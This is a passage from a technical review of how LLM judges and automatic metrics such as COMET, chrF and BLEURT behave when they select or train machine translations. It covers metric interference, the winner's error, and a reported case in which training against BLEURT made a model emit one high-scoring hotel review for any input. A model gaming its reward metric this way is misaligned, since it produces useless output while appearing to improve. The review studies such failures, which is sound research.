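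For English to Icelandic, scores on the lexical metrics fell sharply after selection for every model except the largest, while scores on the neural metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues found that many of the translations mixed in text from irrelevant languages such as Chinese, so the lexical metrics were the better guide here. A fall in chrF after selection can thus accompany better translations or much worse ones.

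Pombal and colleagues tested the judges on only one language pair and one translation model. InstructScore supports two of the four language pairs in the study, and the researchers report no judge results for the other supported pair, English to German. They repeated the COMET and BLEURT selections, but not the judge selections, with larger pools and with Tower-v2-70B. They give the exact versions of both judges but not the rubric for Prometheus, and a different rubric could have led to different choices.

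The judge results have no confidence intervals. The falls of more than two points in chrF are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smallest changes, such as 0.04 on Prometheus and 0.08 on InstructScore, could easily be noise. The translations COMET selected scored better on InstructScore than those Prometheus selected, but the difference was 0.16 error points, so this result is only suggestive.

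Prometheus may also be a poor representative of LLM judges in this task. It was designed to judge chatbot answers, and the same method works better on those. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used Prometheus 2 7B for MBR decoding with 30 answers from each of five Llama models. GPT-4o then compared the selected answers with answers from GPT-4. On average, MBR decoding raised the win rate by 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding, while best-of-n selection by Prometheus without references raised it by 1.7 points. For the model examined in detail, the benefit levelled off at around 20 candidates, the pool size in the translation experiment.

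Prometheus learned to grade from GPT-4, so GPT-4o is not a fully independent check on it, but a human study by Wu and colleagues supported GPT-4o's verdicts. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal and colleagues found that Prometheus 2 7B ranked translations of book passages little better than chance. They also had it pick the best of 30 chat answers in French, Chinese and Hindi. Its picks had an expected win rate of 62.6% against answers produced by greedy decoding, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B. Success at selecting chat answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can select translations.

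InstructScore's selections also scored lower on COMET and chrF, even though InstructScore agreed with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations nearly as well as COMET-22 did. Prometheus's weakness in translation therefore cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Tests with newer judges

The closest test with newer judges comes from the translation company Yaraku. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemma 3 27B to select from up to 32 candidate translations of paragraphs and whole documents, from English to Japanese and from Japanese to English. Unlike Pombal and colleagues, they used best-of-n selection.

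They tried two prompts. GEMBA-DA asks for a rating from 0 to 100. EAPrompt asks for a list of errors and takes off eight times as much for a major error as for a minor one. To evaluate the selected translations, they used BLEURT, COMET and GPT-4.1-mini, which had the reference and the GEMBA-DA prompt. These are the results with ALMA-7B, a Llama-based translation model:

| Selection from 32 candidates | GPT-4.1-mini | BLEURT | COMET |
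|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single candidate) | 47.39 | 47.77 | 72.62 |
| CometKiwi | 58.15 | 52.48 | 77.71 |
| Gemma with GEMBA-DA | 60.81 | 51.14 | 76.54 |
| Gemma with EAPrompt | 51.53 | 48.57 | 71.30 |

With EAPrompt, part of the earlier pattern returned. The GPT judge's score rose by more than four points, while COMET fell by 1.32. COMET fell further as the pool grew, from 72.88 with two candidates to 72.40 with eight and 71.30 with 32. The baseline here is a single sampled candidate, so the difference between sampling and greedy decoding cannot explain the decline. BLEURT rose slightly, so whether quality appeared to rise or fall again depended on the choice of neural metric.

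Selecting with the same Gemma model and GEMBA-DA raised all three scores by several points for all three translation models, so selection by an LLM judge does not have to lower COMET. GPT-4.1-mini gave higher scores to the selections made with the prompt it also used for scoring, and COMET gave higher scores to those made by CometKiwi, a closely related metric, so neither gives a neutral ranking of the two methods. But both methods improved on the single candidate by every measure.

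Mrozinski and colleagues point to two flaws in EAPrompt. If the judge's output is faulty and lists no errors, the candidate gets a perfect score. The judge may also mark only one major error in a nonsensical translation, while it can find more individual errors in an understandable one. Such mistakes are more likely to decide the winner when there are more candidates. The researchers added a category for critical errors with a much heavier penalty, but this helped only a little, and COMET still fell to 71.88 with 32 candidates.

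Inflation of a judge's own score also appears in newer work. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which describes a system for translating classical texts, uses one judge to steer translation and takes its reported scores from another, GPT-4o-mini. Reporting the steering judge's scores instead would have inflated every headline figure, and by different amounts for different versions of the system. Such uneven inflation can change which version appears to be best.

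Stronger judges can pick translations that people prefer, at least in some language pairs. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the Amsterdam team took eight translations of each text from WMT's 2025 competition, all already rated by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared every pair in both orders, and the team selected the translation with the best record. For English to Russian, Gemini's choice was the annotators' favourite in 36.0% of 200 texts, compared with 17.5% for the largest version of MetricX and 12.5% for a random pick. For English to Chinese, the figures were 20.2% for Gemini and 18.2% for MetricX, a difference of four texts out of 198.

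The translations in the Amsterdam test came from many systems, so they probably varied more in quality than 20 samples from one model. The team did not report how selection by Gemini changed COMET or chrF scores.

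## Why selecting by a score inflates that score

An imperfect score overrates the translations it selects, even if it favours no particular kind of text. The highest-scoring of twenty candidates is often good, but the judge has often overrated it too. This is enough to explain why Prometheus and InstructScore each gave their best scores to their own selections, but not why those selections scored lower than greedy decoding on COMET and chrF.

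### Direct and indirect interference

Metric interference is the use of the same or a related metric both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. Pombal and colleagues define it with two equations. Ordinarily, a metric M estimates quality from the source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference r:

$$\hat{q} = M(x,\ h(x),\ r)$$

Under interference, a metric M′ has influenced the translation:

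$$\hat{q} = M(x,\ h(x; M'),\ r)$$

The interfering metric, M′, can be M itself, as when Prometheus grades translations it selected. It can also be a different metric that makes some of the same mistakes as M, perhaps because both were trained on the same human ratings.

Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished translations, as in best-of-n selection and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric is used in training, either to select examples or to reward outputs, because it then affects translations only through the model's parameters. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more.

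Even under direct interference, the score used to select a translation can differ from the score researchers report. In best-of-n selection by quality estimation, the two can be the same number. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) point out in *When is more search useful?* that in MBR decoding, the metric is computed against the model's own samples for selection and against a human reference for reporting.

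Selecting translations with a metric usually raises the reported score on that metric, but not always. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) drew 256 English-to-German candidates per sentence from a small translation model and used BLEU to select among them. When the selection used only four sampled translations as references, the selected output scored 1.7 BLEU points lower than unselected output against the human reference. With 256, it scored 0.9 points higher. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score in both cases, by 7.2 points with four references and 8.0 with 256.

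### The winner's error

Suppose that a judge's score is a translation's true quality plus an error, and that the errors average zero:

| Candidate | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| B | 78 | −2 | 76 |
| C | 76 | +5 | 81 |

The average score and the average quality are both 78, so the judge is accurate on average. But it selects C, the worst of the three, because C has the largest positive error. In other pools the best candidate will win, but the winner's error will still tend to be positive, because a positive error helps a candidate win.

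A simple model gives the size of the effect. The figures that follow are an illustration, not measurements. They assume that quality and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality among candidates for the same source text. Let κₙ be the expected highest value among n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then, on average,

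$$\text{winner's score} = \text{average score} + \kappa_n\,\sigma_{\text{score}}$$

$$\text{winner's quality} = \text{average quality} + \rho\,\kappa_n\,\sigma_{\text{quality}}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation within the pool. For 20 candidates, κ is about 1.87. The table gives the winner's advantage over the average candidate, in standard deviations:

| Candidates | Score | Quality if ρ = 0.2 | Quality if ρ = 0.6 |
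|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.94 |

The score column is the same for a good judge and a bad one, so a large gain on the judge's own score is not evidence that the judge chose well.

When the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, a fraction ρ² of the gain on the judge's scale reflects better quality and the rest is error. If scores within a pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring of 20 candidates is about 18.7 points above the average. With ρ = 0.6, about 6.7 of those points reflect better quality and 12 are error. With ρ = 0.2, less than one point reflects better quality.

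Animal breeders and statisticians have long used versions of this result, and Hu and Tang (2026) apply it to language models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their experiments, Qwen models proposed four rewrites of their own instructions at a time and kept the best if it improved on the current version. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of about six percentage points, but overestimated it where a few rewrites were extremely bad.

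Hu and Tang could shrink the inflation with more test questions, because the error in their scores came from using so few. After 11 to 20 rounds, the measured accuracy overstated the real accuracy by 13.6 points with 16 questions and by 1.7 with 256. When a judge selects translations, more test sentences don't reduce the inflation, because each sentence has its own pool of candidates and the winner's score tends to be too high. More sentences only make the estimate of the inflation more precise.

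The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If all twenty are nearly identical, the standard deviations are close to zero and selection changes almost nothing. The results of Garcia Gilabert and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured four models' uncertainty about the next token during greedy decoding and compared it with the gain in COMET score when the pool grew from one candidate to 1,024. The rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 when COMET also selected the translations, and between 0.35 and 0.43 when CometKiwi selected them. Part of the apparent benefit on uncertain sentences may therefore come from using COMET both to select translations and to score them.

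MBR decoding removes some of a judge's error, because it averages many scores for each candidate. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) show which part in *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Let û be a person's rating of a candidate, uⱼ the metric's score when the j-th sample is the reference, and ū the average of the m scores. Then

$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{u} - u_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\bar{u} - u_j)^2$$

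The first term is the average squared error of the single scores, which Kamigaito and colleagues call bias. The second, which they call diversity, is how much the single scores differ from one another. Suppose a person rates a translation 70 and the metric's scores are 60, 75 and 90. The equation gives 175 − 150 = 25, so the average is 5 points off, although two of the three scores are 10 and 20 points off. If the scores are 80, 85 and 90, the equation gives about 242 − 17 = 225, so the average is 15 points off. Averaging cancels errors that change with the reference, but if a judge overrates ornate translations whatever the reference, MBR decoding will overrate them too.

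### When selection produces a loss

In the normal model, selection on its own raises average quality as long as ρ is positive, but by less than the winner's score indicates.

Experiments comparing selected translations with unselected samples fit this prediction. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated up to 30 translations of each text with three LLMs and selected the best with a larger version of CometKiwi. Selecting from just two candidates clearly improved on a single translation, and larger pools raised most of the other metrics further. Human annotators also preferred selected translations to a first attempt, but in that comparison the model had repeatedly revised its own work, so selection was only part of the difference.

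*GRRM* (2026), which introduces a model for ranking groups of translations, reports a similar gain with pools of only four translations. For one translation model, an LLM judge scored the selected translations over five points higher than the average sample. Beam search, which involves no sampling, remained competitive with the selected translations on BLEURT.

How much quality rises depends on ρ, and the agreement figures that developers publish can overstate ρ. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better answers than others from every model. In translation,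 a judge that detects which source texts are hard will agree better with people overall, but this does not help it choose between two translations of the same text.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a smaller set of 500 prompts and measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved. A share of 0% means the judge chose no better than chance, and 100% means it always chose the best answer. Under the normal model, this share should equal ρ.

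| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The match is close for such a simple model. The match was much worse in a pilot that used four samples from a single model, which is closer to the usual situation in translation. In the pilot, the correlation was 0.29 and the share was only 2.2%, but there were just 24 prompts.

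A comparison with greedy decoding brings in another quantity, the difference between the average candidate and the greedy translation. Suppose the average candidate's quality is 0.5 standard deviations below that of greedy output. With 20 candidates, the selected translation compares with the greedy one as follows:

- with ρ = 0.2, −0.5 + 0.2 × 1.87 = −0.13
- with ρ = 0.6, −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.87 = +0.62

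Selecting with the first judge gives slightly worse translations than greedy decoding, while selecting with the second gives clearly better ones. Selection breaks even with greedy decoding at a correlation of 0.27. On their own scales, both judges would show a large improvement over greedy output, about 1.77 standard deviations for the first and 1.57 for the second. The worse judge shows the larger gain because its scores barely reflect the pool's lower quality.

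Pombal and colleagues' candidate pools may also have been weaker than greedy output, because selecting by chrF raised chrF itself by at most 0.25 points over greedy decoding in any of the four language directions.

A loss can also arise when a judge's errors favour translations that the evaluation metric penalises. For example, a judge that rewards added explanations would tend to pick candidates that COMET and chrF penalise for saying more than the reference. Its scores could then correlate negatively with those metrics, in which case its choices would score worse than random ones. Rare, very large errors, such as a top score for a nonsensical translation, can also cause a loss. The normal model leaves out such errors, and they are more likely to determine which translation is selected when the pool is larger.

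The translations Prometheus selected scored 0.80 COMET points below greedy output. If the average candidate was less than 0.80 points below greedy output, random selection would have scored higher on average, and a weak candidate pool cannot fully explain Prometheus's result.

### Ties and paraphrases

A scale from 1 to 5 makes selection less effective because many candidates get the same grade. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to eight of twenty candidates and the system picks one of the eight at random. Even if these are the eight best, their average quality is only 0.93 standard deviations above the pool's, about half the 1.87 for the single best. For a judge with an underlying correlation of 0.4 and a pool averaging 0.5 standard deviations below greedy output, ties turn a gain of 0.25 standard deviations over greedy output into a loss of 0.13.

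Ties are common even on finer scales. Landesberg let GPT-5 use any score from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 different values and tied on 67% of the pairs. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, a random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74, so most of the benefit of having one excellent answer is lost. Exact ties were probably a minor problem when Prometheus selected translations by MBR decoding, but its coarse grades still lose information before they are averaged.

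Lexical metrics also fall because they measure overlap with the reference's particular wording. Greedy decoding tends to produce common wordings, which have a fair chance of matching the reference, while random samples contain more unusual ones. A judge that scores two correct wordings equally won't favor the more common one, so chrF and BLEU can fall even if the selected translations are no worse than the greedy ones.

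The pools of Soetedjo and colleagues show how hard it is to guess the translator's wording. The table compares unselected output, the selections of each metric and the best that any selector could have achieved, with 256 samples as references:

| Metric | Unselected | Selected by the same metric | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.2 | 24.1 | 41.9 |
| chrF | 50.4 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
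| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 |

MBR decoding achieved about three quarters of the possible COMET gain when it used COMET, but about a twentieth of the possible BLEU gain when it used BLEU. The pools contained translations much closer to the reference's wording, but selecting for agreement with the other samples did not find them. Selecting by COMET lowered BLEU by 0.5 points and raised chrF by about as much. Selecting by BLEURT lowered BLEU by 1.4 points.

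Paraphrase can explain much of the fall in chrF after selection by Prometheus and InstructScore. It explains the fall in COMET less well, because COMET compares meaning more than wording.

### Changes in single translations

Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual English-to-Chinese translations, which offer a closer test of this account than averages do. They started with Tower-v2-7B using greedy decoding and measured how each sentence's COMET and chrF scores changed under two alternatives. The first was the larger Tower-v2-70B, also with greedy decoding, so no metric selected the translations. The second was Tower-v2-7B with COMET selecting the translations.

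Without selection, the two metrics agreed on the direction of the change for over 70% of the sentences. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between COMET and chrF for translations of the same source, and under the normal model that correlation implies agreement on about 73% of sentences.

With COMET selection, agreement between COMET and chrF fell to about 63%, and in roughly 33% of cases they disagreed in COMET's favour. The fall in the average chrF score thus came from a minority of sentences. The two metrics still moved together for most sentences, so a higher COMET score after selection carries some information.

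The distortion was clearest in sentences whose chrF did not change, where COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to a published conversion from COMET differences to human preferences, if two ordinary systems differed by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that the conversion doesn't hold under interference. The winner's error would produce such a gain even if quality had not changed. But chrF misses improvements that leave the overlap with the reference unchanged, so some of the gain may be real.

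Comparing COMET with human scores avoids that ambiguity. Pombal and colleagues used English-to-Chinese translations that people had rated for WMT in 2024. They compared GPT-4, which had the highest human ratings in that language pair, and Tower-v2-70B with COMET selection against four systems that had not used COMET. They found the same distortion, in that for a given difference in human scores, COMET scores favored the translations selected with COMET over GPT-4's. In that year's competition, Tower with COMET selection ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human evaluation.

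This is the most direct evidence that selection inflates COMET scores beyond any real improvement, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection. Tower and GPT-4 are different models, and COMET may favour Tower's style even without selection. Comparing human ratings of Tower's selected and greedy translations would settle whether selection inflates the scores.

When translations were selected by BLEURT score, COMET also rose relative to chrF, though less strongly, even though it had not been used for selection. BLEURT and COMET scores for translations of the same source have a correlation of 0.75, the highest of any pair of neural metrics in the study.

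The normal model can illustrate why a related metric is a poor check. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Selecting the candidate that scores highest on the first metric out of 20 would then raise the second metric's score by 0.25 × 1.87 = 0.47 standard deviations, entirely because the selected translation is better. If the metrics' correlation with each other is 0.75 instead, the second score rises by 1.40 standard deviations, and two thirds of that rise comes from errors the metrics share. The correlations of COMET and BLEURT with quality are unknown here, so the share for them could be larger or smaller.

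Selecting translations by one metric does not necessarily inflate a related metric's scores by much. Prometheus and InstructScore were both trained on text from GPT-4, but selecting by either one raised the other's scores only slightly. Although COMET and BLEURT are closely related, selecting by either one slightly lowered the other's average score for English to Chinese.

### Filtering training data

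Indirect interference had milder effects in the same study. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 2B, to translate with 80,000 examples from a collection of 10 million. They drew the examples at random or took those that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET, without reference | MetricX, without reference (lower is better) |
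|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On each of the three metrics, the model trained on data filtered by that metric scored best. Pombal and colleagues take this as a warning against evaluating with a single metric. But nearly all the other metrics also improved, including the lexical ones. Such broad improvement did not occur when a metric was used to select translations. Filtering by CometKiwi improved every score in all four language directions.

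The metrics' bias toward data they had selected did not extend to the other directions. For English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on data selected by CometKiwi scored highest on all three metrics. For German to English, filtering by xCOMET lowered the xCOMET score from 80.22 to 79.51. Interference alone cannot produce this pattern, which suggests that CometKiwi selected better data.

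Filtering could also make the model worse. For English to German, selecting data with xCOMET lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, while the xCOMET score rose from 61.23 to 63.00. Someone who saw only the xCOMET score would have thought the filtering had improved the model.

The effect is milder even though the filtering is stricter. The 80,000 examples kept out of 10 million are the top 0.8%, and their average score under the normal model is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20. A likely reason is that the metric's error on any one training example has little influence on the finished model. The model learns patterns that recur across thousands of examples, while one-off errors largely cancel out. When the model translates a new text, no metric selects a translation whose score is too high by chance.

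### BLEURT's universal translations

Using a metric to train a model directly can do much more damage, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They took small translation models that already worked and trained them further with a metric as the reward. Each model produced 12 candidates for each sentence, the metric scored them against the reference, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. This repeated for up to several thousand steps, so every round of candidates after the first came from a model already trained on the metric's scores.

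With BLEURT as the reward, the English-to-German model stopped translating. It produced the same clumsy German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. Its BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative.

The review got a high BLEURT score whatever the reference was. Most BLEURT scores lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues called such texts universal translations. MBR decoding would not protect against them, because a text that scores well against every reference also scores well against every other candidate.

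Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the translation model's training data, which contained many like it, so the model could easily produce one. They suspected that BLEURT did not penalize the review because its own training data came from similar texts. A second metric, BARTScore, led a German-to-English model to repeat the word "Mallorca" over and over.

Selecting from a pool is less prone to such failures, because an ordinary translation model is very unlikely to produce a hotel review among twenty translations of a news sentence. Training, however, can move the model towards whatever the metric overrates. This case therefore goes against what Pombal and colleagues expected, which was that direct interference does more harm than indirect interference. How much the metric can change the output seems to matter more than whether it is used during training or afterwards.

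The experiment used small models and metrics that are now several years old, so it doesn't show how often current metrics fail. Even in this experiment, the collapse depended on the metric and the translation direction. Training with BLEURT caused it for English to German and English to Chinese, but also raised COMET scores when the models translated into English. Training with COMET never caused a collapse, although it lowered BLEU scores in every direction.

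## Whether lower scores on established metrics mean worse translations

The translations that Prometheus and InstructScore selected scored lower than greedy output on COMET and chrF. It is tempting to conclude that they were worse, but Pombal and colleagues collected no human ratings of them. Without ratings, the conclusion depends on an argument:

1. COMET and chrF fell when the judges selected the translations.
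2. COMET and chrF track human preference.
3. They still track it when the translations under comparison are all fairly good.
4. They still track it when a judge has selected the translations.
5. Therefore, the selected translations were worse.

The fall in metric scores is well established for these two judges, at least from Chinese to English. But not every LLM judge causes it, since COMET scores rose by several points when Mrozinski and colleagues selected translations using Gemma 3 27B and a simple rating prompt. The other three premises need more testing.

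### Ranking whole systems

The strongest reason to trust the metrics is that they rank whole systems much as people do. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared chrF with the human ratings from WMT's 2026 translation competition. Most of the language pairs had no human reference, so the team selected machine translations to use as substitutes. On 1,363 segments that also had a human reference, they compared chrF's ranking of 30 systems with the annotators' ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.82 with the human reference and 0.83 with the substitutes, so chrF put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order as the annotators did. Across all sixteen language pairs, with 38 systems and only the substitute references, tau was 0.63, or about eight in ten pairs of systems.

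chrF scores did not always match the annotators' judgments. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF of any system against the substitute references but came eighth with the annotators. It had produced 23% of those references, which probably explains its high score.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report a more serious failure in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most language pairs, the organisers ranked systems by the average of five scores, three from the metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi, and two from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, using the GEMBA-ESA prompt. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in this ranking in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the top systems, and the overall winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers had hoped that GEMBA-ESA would reduce the advantage of systems that select translations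 by metric, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward in training.

Both these scores were too high. A link between the system and the score probably explains the first case and may explain the second. COMET had no such link to the translations that Prometheus and InstructScore selected, so neither case is a reason to think COMET underrated them.

### Ranking good translations of the same text

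A selected translation and a greedy one come from the same model and may both be good, so comparing them is harder than comparing a weak system with a strong one. The University of Amsterdam's entry to the 2026 competition provides some of the best evidence that metrics do badly at this. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a round-robin tournament in which an LLM judge compares every pair of candidates in both orders. Let S[i, j] be the verdict when candidate i comes first and j second, with 1 for a win by i, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The candidate with the highest score wins:

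$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j} S[i,j] \;-\; \sum_{j} S[j,i]$$

A candidate that beats another in both orders gains 1 − (−1) = 2 points. If the judge always prefers the first translation, both verdicts are 1 and cancel out. A tournament among eight candidates takes 56 comparisons.

Swapping the order of the two translations matters most with weaker judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 13.5% of English-to-Chinese translation pairs when it answered without reasoning first, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 51.4%.

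The team also measured how well judges and metrics ranked the eight human-rated translations in each of its pools, which were drawn from up to 18 systems in WMT's 2025 competition. It used a version of Kendall's tau that counts ties as neither right nor wrong. A tau of 23% means that right orderings outnumbered wrong ones by 23 in every 100 pairs.

| Ranked by | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
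|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 20.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without reasoning | 16.7 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| CometKiwi, largest version | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Every judge did better than every metric. Kanojia and colleagues found the metrics similarly weak on 25,824 translations from the same competition. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, all used without reference translations, put between 56% and 58% of pairs in the order people preferred, compared with 50% by chance.

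Automatic scores can also differ widely for a single translation. Kocmi and colleagues used each of their five scores to rank the systems' translations of each paragraph, then divided each ranking into ten bands. In 56% of cases, a translation's highest and lowest bands were at least four apart, and in 24% they were at least six apart.

The Amsterdam comparison is only limited evidence against COMET-22 and chrF, because they use a reference and all the metrics it tested worked without one. In WMT's 2025 tests on deliberately difficult texts, scores from both metrics matched human judgments of individual translations better than GPT-4.1's did. The best judges in the Amsterdam test are newer than GPT-4.1 and may also be better than COMET-22 and chrF, but the team did not compare them. Both judges and metrics would also find it harder to rank samples from a single model than the mix of systems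 in that test.

Human ratings are noisy too, and WMT generally collected two for each translation in 2025, so even a perfect judge would score well below 100 in this test.

Poor agreement on single translations does not refute the argument, because the falls in COMET and chrF are averages over a whole test set. Suppose one system is better than another on each of 1,000 sentences, and a metric scores the better translation higher only 56% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will favour the better system on about 560 sentences. That is nearly four standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance, so the metric would almost certainly rank the better system higher overall. Averaging fails only when the errors are biased in one direction, for example against the kind of translation that the judge prefers.

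### Scoring selected translations

Metrics' errors can be strongly biased in one direction on selected text. To build their substitute references, Kanojia and colleagues had seven models produce up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents. They chose among these mainly by MetricX score, with a penalty for text in the wrong language. They entered the selected translations in the 2026 competition as if they were a translation system's output, so WMT's annotators rated them along with the other systems' translations.

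When the selected translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged 81.4 out of 100, within about two points of the six strongest competing systems. When it came from one of five smaller open models, it averaged 65.2, 14 to 17 points behind all six systems on the same segments. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry averaged 82.5 on these segments and 82.8 on the others, so these segments were no harder to translate.

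TranslateGemma, one of the open models, got the best average MetricX score, ahead of Gemini and GPT-5.5. But the annotators gave its selected documents an average of 54.1, compared with 80.9 for Gemini's and 79.0 for GPT-5.5's. The gap was largest on spoken texts, possibly because MetricX was given only an automatic transcript, while the annotators judged the translations against the video.

An earlier version of the selector combined the rankings of MetricX and CometKiwi and had no penalty for the wrong language. It selected Russian text for 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh.

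These errors are large, but MetricX scored translations that it had helped to select, whereas COMET played no part in Prometheus's or InstructScore's selections. If COMET shares some of Prometheus's mistakes, it overrates the translations Prometheus selected, and the fall of 0.80 points understates the true loss of quality. Shared mistakes could therefore explain a rise in a related metric after selection, but not a fall.

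A fall in COMET could still be misleading if errors in the COMET and Prometheus scores run in opposite directions. Prometheus might correctly reward free wording that COMET wrongly penalises. COMET might also underrate sampled text in general, which would favour the greedy baseline because it involved no sampling. Pombal and colleagues' results offer no particular evidence for either possibility.

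For chrF, there is such evidence. In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, selection by BLEURT lowered chrF by almost five points while professional translators found fewer errors. The reranking study by Tan and colleagues points the same way. The table gives the annotators' average ratings of English-to-Japanese translations from all five Qwen2.5 models, with CometKiwi-22 making the selections:

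| Model | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | +16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | +22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | +9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | +5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | +5.16 |

The human reference translations averaged 73.49, slightly below the largest model's selected output. The figures are approximate because each setting had only 50 segments, and the 7B model's random samples were even rated below the 3B model's. Gains over greedy decoding would probably be smaller than these gains over random samples, because a random sample is often worse than greedy output.

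The lexical scores barely reflected this improvement. Averaged over six language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ rose until the pool reached 16 to 32 candidates, then declined slightly. From English to Chinese, for example, the 7B model's BLEU score was 35.2 for one sample, 35.8 for the best of eight and 35.4 for the best of 1,024. There were no human ratings for Chinese, so these scores can't be compared directly with human judgments, but lexical metrics can miss large gains from selection.

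CometKiwi-22 probably selected well here, despite being close to chance in the Amsterdam test, because the candidates were different. A small model's 1,024 samples include many bad translations, and a metric can reject those without being able to rank the good ones. Kanojia and colleagues found that the three metrics agreed closely overall in their own pools, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, but mainly because all three could separate usable translations from broken ones.

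How reliable COMET's scores are for Prometheus's selections therefore depends partly on how much the candidates varied in quality. If the pools contained some clearly bad translations and Prometheus often chose them, COMET would probably have given those choices noticeably lower scores. If nearly all the candidates were good, a fall of 0.80 points would be weaker evidence that Prometheus chose worse translations.

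### Whether Prometheus can see what COMET misses

A defender of the judges could reply that Prometheus recognises good translations that COMET underrates. Prometheus does select well among chat answers, as Pombal and colleagues found in *M-Prometheus*. They ran the same best-of-30 test with other judges. A win rate of 50% against greedy output means that selection brought no benefit:

| Judge | Win rate against greedy output |
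|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training as a judge | 55.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 62.6% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 62.8% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 63.0% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 66.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 64.4% |

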